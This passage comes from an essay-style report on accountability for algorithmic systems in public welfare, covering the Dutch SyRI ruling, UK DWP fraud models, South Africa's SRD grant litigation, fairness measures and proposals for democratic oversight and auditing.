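A public body that can't manage without its supplier also has a weaker bargaining position, because it can't credibly threaten to stop using a faulty system. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warns that the public sector relies on a few large technology companies and criticizes the government for being too comfortable with this. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing, and that they specify whether the institution can change suppliers or shut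 down the system without losing essential data or services. A public body can secure these terms most easily before signing.

### Knowing that a system exists

From 2014, Dutch law allowed the national government to use a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). It combined records on work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. The government used it in selected neighborhoods, mostly poor ones. Anyone could read the law, but the authorities didn't automatically tell people that the system had processed their data or flagged them.

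People need to know that a system exists, which they can learn from a register, and that an institution has used it on them, which they can learn from an individual notice. A fairness measure adds information about how the system treats groups of people, which registers and notices normally don't include. It can't reveal a system that the institution has kept secret.

### Compelling an institution to answer

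In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023 and what proportion the department had upheld. He also asked for both rates by protected characteristic, such as age, sex, race or disability. In effect, he was asking for each group's selection rate and precision.

The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures. The department said it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and listed its other work against fraud and error, including more reviews of Universal Credit claims. That answer could be true even if a model helped to choose claims for review, since a review is not formally a fraud investigation. Spencer could ask a follow-up question about this, but only if he suspected that the careful wording had left it out.

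A legally defined fairness measure would make such an answer harder to give. If the law required selection rates for every model that singles out claims for extra checks, the department would have to report them whatever it called the checks. But someone would still need the power to penalize the department if it reported nothing.

MPs have made some progress by asking repeatedly. The DWP also uses a model to look for fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are loans to claimants who are waiting for their first payment. The department's most senior official told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that MPs then asked to see the results of a fairness assessment, in confidence if necessary. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International and the campaign group Big Brother Watch accused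 the department in July 2025 of surrounding its AI systems with a "wall of secrecy".

The department has since published an assessment of the advances model for the year to March 2025. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, it emphasized that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. That figure measures effectiveness and can sound more reassuring than it is. If 5% of advances in the control group were high-risk, compared with 15% of those the model flagged, the model would be three times better, but 85 of every 100 flags would still be false alarms.

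A regulator can sometimes directly compel AI companies to provide evidence, even though they don't answer to a legislature as ministers do. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed the general-purpose AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

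The FTC could do this under its existing power to investigate unfair and deceptive business practices, without a new AI law. But it generally keeps the material it collects in an investigation confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case. The reported demands also don't mention fairness between groups. If a company published a fairness measure, the FTC would have a specific claim to check, and a false figure could itself be a deceptive practice.

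### Testing what the institution says

The Dutch government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers challenged the system in court. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled in *NJCM v. the Netherlands* that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

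The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but they found that the legislation wasn't transparent or verifiable enough. Without access to the model and its indicators, they couldn't check how SyRI reached its results or rule out that it discriminated against people in poor neighborhoods. The government didn't appeal.

The court faulted the state for leaving people no way to find out whether SyRI discriminated, though it did not find that SyRI had done so. This reasoning is close to the argument that an institution owes people the means to tell whether it meets its own standards. The ruling is a limited precedent because the judges were weighing a serious intrusion into privacy. A court might accept less disclosure for a system that used far less personal data.

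Reporting a false positive rate for each group, and letting outsiders check it, could have addressed part of the court's concern, but it would not have shown that the government needed to combine so many records or given flagged people a chance to dispute what the records contained.

### Contesting a decision

Unlike SyRI's risk model, the South African bank check is simple enough for almost anyone to understand, since it is a fixed rule and not a model trained on data. If more than R624 reaches an applicant's account in a month, the agency counts the applicant as having enough to live on. The rule applies regardless of what the money was for, so someone with no income would fail the check if a neighbor sent them R700 to buy the neighbor's groceries.

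The database checks also fail because people can remain on the records of the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund or the student aid scheme after they have stopped earning or studying. The agency rejected these applicants without finding out whether the records were still correct. The state argued that applicants should keep the government's databases up to date. Twala called this argument absurd.

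Even applicants who knew exactly what had gone wrong couldn't correct it, because the regulations barred new evidence on appeal. The state conceded in court that this made appeals too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the organizations that brought the case told the appeal court that the database checks wrongly excluded 33% of people and that 99% of appeals failed. If the agency consults the same faulty records on appeal, it will reject nearly all wrongly rejected applicants a second time, so a high failure rate doesn't show that the original decisions were right.

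Comparing error rates between groups could have missed the problem. The applicants cited 2021 research which estimated that the agency was falsely rejecting 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. Suppose it had rejected exactly 35% of eligible women and 35% of eligible men. The system would satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates while denying food money to over a third of the people entitled to it. The public needs to see each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups.

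Twala rejected the database checks mainly because both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable and the state had not disputed sworn statements from people whom the checks had excluded. Statistics can show that such cases are common, but they don't give a rejected person a hearing or her money. Even among approved applicants, between 10% and 15% went unpaid each month, and a measure based on approvals would count all of them as successes.

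The legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The South African case supports this and also shows that people can monitor a problem for years without having a way to correct it.

### Changing the objective

The court also rejected the state's practice of counting any deposit as income in its checks. Twala held that income means regular money from work or investments, and that financial support means money someone has a right to receive, so an occasional gift is neither. The state objected that this reading could raise the cost of the grant to R60 billion a year. Twala replied that the state may not save money by excluding people who are entitled to help.

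But Twala declined to set the size of the grant, regarding that as the government's job. The court ordered the government to allow in-person applications, increase the grant progressively and raise the income threshold in line with the cost of living (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). A court can reject an unlawful objective in this way, but it usually leaves the choice among lawful objectives to elected politicians.

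Politicians can also change how a system affects people without changing the model. The DWP used to suspend Universal Credit claims flagged by its software while officials investigated them. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs the department had stopped doing this routinely after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". If the model stayed the same, so did its false positive rate, but each false positive now did much less harm. A published error rate would not show this improvement, though it could help people estimate how many claimants would benefit.

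### Stopping a system

SyRI ended because a court ruled against its legal basis. In Amsterdam, the alderman responsible for Smart Check stopped it himself, which is evidence of good judgment but not of outside control. A different alderman could have kept it running unless the elected city council intervened.

South Africa's government appealed, which ordinarily suspends the order under South African law. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. As Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026), the judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. As of November 25, the appeal court had still not ruled, 22 months after the High Court's decision.

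The case has also delayed a political decision. The social development department had prepared a permanent income support policy to replace the grant, but its deputy minister told Parliament in November that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the judgment, as Damons reports. Going to court can therefore delay decisions by elected politicians as well as force them to act.

A fairness measure could make it quicker to stop the use of a model by setting the point at which it must be suspended. For example, a legislature could require a benefits office to suspend any model that wrongly flags more than 5% of honest claimants in any group. The office and its critics would then argue about whether the measured rate was correct rather than what rate is acceptable. But the rule would work only if someone could enforce it, and it would not help people who object to scoring claimants at all.

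### Who should decide what a system maximizes

In *Algorithms for the People* (2023), the political theorist Josh Simons argues that prediction is political because people must choose what to predict, which records to learn from and what to do with the result, and each choice favors some interests over others. One of his examples is a tool that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when someone reports possible neglect. It relies on records of public services, so it has more information about families who use them than about those who can pay for private help. Even if the county equalized the tool's error rates, it would still have to decide whether a high score should lead to an investigation or an offer of support.

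Simons thinks discrimination law is too narrow to govern such choices. He proposes legislation that would give institutions a positive duty to advance political equality when they use prediction, so that the law would not rely only on individuals to prove that someone had wronged them.

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe make a more formal argument in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They criticize the leading definitions of fairness for permitting any inequality that differences in "merit" seem to justify, for covering only how the algorithm treats people and not the inequality that already surrounds it, and for comparing groups while ignoring inequality within them.

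Suppose a college has 100 scholarships and 200 applicants, half from rich districts and half from poor ones. At first it doesn't know how well prepared they are, so it draws lots, and about 50 scholarships go to each group. It then buys a model that perfectly predicts exam results. The model selects 80 applicants from the rich districts, whose schools prepared them better, and 20 from the poor ones. Applicants with equal predicted results now get equal treatment, so the college is fairer by the standard of merit, but the inequality between the groups has grown.

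Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to study power. An analyst works backward from an algorithm's decisions to find how much weight each person's interests would need for those decisions to be the best ones. For example, suppose a benefits office investigates people in group A when their score exceeds 0.60 and people in group B when it exceeds 0.75. A threshold of t implies that a needless investigation is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed irregular claim, which is 1.5 times for group A and 3 times for group B. If a missed claim is equally bad in both groups, the office is acting as if a needless investigation were half as bad for someone in group A as for someone in group B.

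This calculation reveals a priority that officials may never have stated, but not the reason for it. They may have intended the difference or accepted a vendor's settings. The calculation also depends on the scores being accurate for both groups.

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), Kasy argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI systems need can choose the objective those systems maximize. He therefore sees the central conflict as one between the people who control these resources and everyone else, rather than between humans and machines. He proposes democratic control, so that the people a system affects have a say in what it maximizes.

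Democratic control doesn't guarantee a just objective. An elected government in South Africa set the rules that excluded people from the grant, and it took a judge to reject those rules. A majority of voters may also prefer lower taxes to fewer wrongful rejections, especially if most of them will never apply. Democratic oversight therefore requires legal rights that a majority can't easily override.

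In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed a "power test" that would bring these concerns into ordinary audits. They warn of "bias laundering", in which officials turn a political choice into a technical target and an auditor then certifies the system against it. The political choice then reaches the public with the auditor's approval, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

The auditor would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. When asking who benefits, the auditor would also consider the burdens an institution shifts to other people. For example, if a city saves 1,000 hours of staff time but claimants spend 5,000 extra hours finding documents, the auditor should count the claimants' extra hours as part of the system's performance. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to have standing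 to influence a system's objective before an institution uses the system.

The test doesn't require a new agency, because institutions could add its questions to the audits and impact assessments they already carry out. South African courts already require some of the same answers. In a ruling that Twala quotes, the Constitutional Court held that an agency defending a social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. Auditors lack a court's authority, so if a city answers that its vendor chose the objective and claimants can't contest it, an auditor can report this, but someone else has to require a change.

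### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to one common version of democratic control, the demand that more people take part more directly in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use.

His objection about legitimacy is that many uses of AI don't involve the kind of power that needs democratic approval. This is convincing for a spam filter or for software that spots faulty parts in a factory. It is much weaker for AI in a benefits office, which claims authority over people who can't apply elsewhere.

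He also argues that new forms of participation would be redundant, because legislatures, agencies and courts already govern these matters. The South African case partly supports him, since the judge relied on the 1996 constitution and needed no special law on algorithms. But existing bodies can't use their powers well without information. British MPs already had the right to question the DWP, but the department had no duty to produce the figures.

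Participation is also burdensome, and Himmelreich thinks its burdens lead to injustice. Meetings favor people with free time and confidence, while a single parent with two jobs may have to stay at home even if the city pays participants. A public measure can reduce this burden somewhat, because people who can't attend a series of evening committee meetings may still have ten minutes to read a clear table.

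His fourth objection is that participants may be morally shortsighted and neglect people who are absent, such as future claimants or members of a small minority. For example, some participants in the health insurance survey chose to train the model only on data from white people. Reporting results separately for each group makes such neglect easier to notice, but a majority could still not care.

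Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate these demands. If a welfare system humiliates poor people, they need better treatment and more money rather than a role in designing its software. The members of Amsterdam's Participation Council might have agreed, since they wanted the city to deal with living costs and officials' distrust. One reply is that claimants often have to gain some power before anyone treats them better. #PayTheGrants, one of the organizations behind the South African case, organizes working-class communities to defend their right to social security, and without such groups there would have been no case.

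Himmelreich still wants to improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions, which fits everything in the definition of democratic oversight. His argument counts against asking every claimant to help set a threshold, but it is consistent with letting an elected council demand the error rates, question the official who chose the threshold and overrule that official.

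### Community auditors

Oversight bodies would still need a way to learn what the public cares about. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how 110 people without specialist training assessed descriptions of public AI systems. Each participant judged up to three of 13 scenarios, such as allocating public housing or detecting immigration fraud. They rated how risky a mistake would be, named groups that the system might harm and chose which group the designers should focus on to limit bias.

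On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for the system detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for the one optimizing renewable energy. Some people were generally more worried than others, and these stable differences explained about 37% of the variation in the ratings, but participants also responded to the particular case. Jackson and colleagues conclude that good auditors reason about values as well as detect errors.

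Their views on fairness were less consistent. About 74% disagreed that AI should rely only on objective data to be fair, and 90% agreed that it should consider people's needs and well-being. But almost half also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider people's needs, though some may have misunderstood a question. The groups they thought a system might harm also didn't always match the groups they wanted designers to prioritize. So an oversight body can't infer people's priorities from their concerns alone.

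The study provides only limited evidence that ordinary people can audit real systems. Participants read short descriptions, without access to records or error rates and with no officials to question. Before the task, the researchers showed them a video about bias in AI and removed anyone who failed a short quiz on it. Participants also saw sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker who looks for harm to vulnerable groups, which may have taught them what kind of answer to give. The researchers compared participants' risk ratings with expert ratings that the research team had produced itself.

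Community auditors could be more useful if they had a fairness measure. For example, they might see that 10% of honest people in one group face an investigation, compared with 4.4% in another. They could then discuss questions that no figure can settle, such as whether investigations are worth that burden and what else the city could do.

### Money, seats and capture

At present, charities often pay for oversight. Two nonprofit organizations brought the South African case in 2023, and a nonprofit law center represented them. Civil society groups also led the case against SyRI. Donors' interests and patience therefore partly determine which systems come before a judge. A government could instead add the cost of independent testing to every project's budget, or charge vendors a fee. Vendors would probably raise their prices to cover the fee, but the price of a system would then include the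 cost of checking it. In either case, the institution and its vendor should not choose who gets the money.

Deciding who should represent affected people is also hard. An elected council represents all residents, but it may not include anyone who has recently claimed benefits. An advocacy group knows the system well but answers mainly to its members. A body of current grant recipients would leave out everyone the checks had wrongly rejected. A list of rejected applicants would still omit people who never managed to apply online.

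The community auditors came from Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and tended to be young and educated. They were asked about software for detecting immigration fraud, but only five of the 130 who responded identified as immigrants or refugees. An oversight body could do better by combining elected members with people chosen by lot from current, former and rejected claimants, and by recruiting some of them in person.

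Even a well-funded body can depend too much on those it oversees. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (November 2026) reported an admission that the auditors who check the quality of British benefit assessments were on secondment from the same private companies whose work they were checking. An auditor who expects to return to a company has a reason not to embarrass it. This case concerned reports written by human assessors, but the same thing could easily happen with algorithms, because few people outside the industry have the skills to audit them.

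An institution can ignore even an independent oversight body. When a committee of British MPs publishes a critical report, the government has two months to respond but doesn't have to accept the recommendations. The duty to respond is still useful, because a minister who rejects a recommendation has to give reasons that journalists and voters can judge. It works better when the committee has asked for something specific, such as the false positive rate for disabled claimants, because a vague reply will then look evasive.

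Legislators can also discourage institutions from delaying. A law could allow a benefits office to use a model for only two years at a time, with each renewal requiring a vote by the elected council after it reviews the latest error rates and the results of an independent test. If the office failed to produce the figures, or the council did not vote, the office would have to stop using the model.
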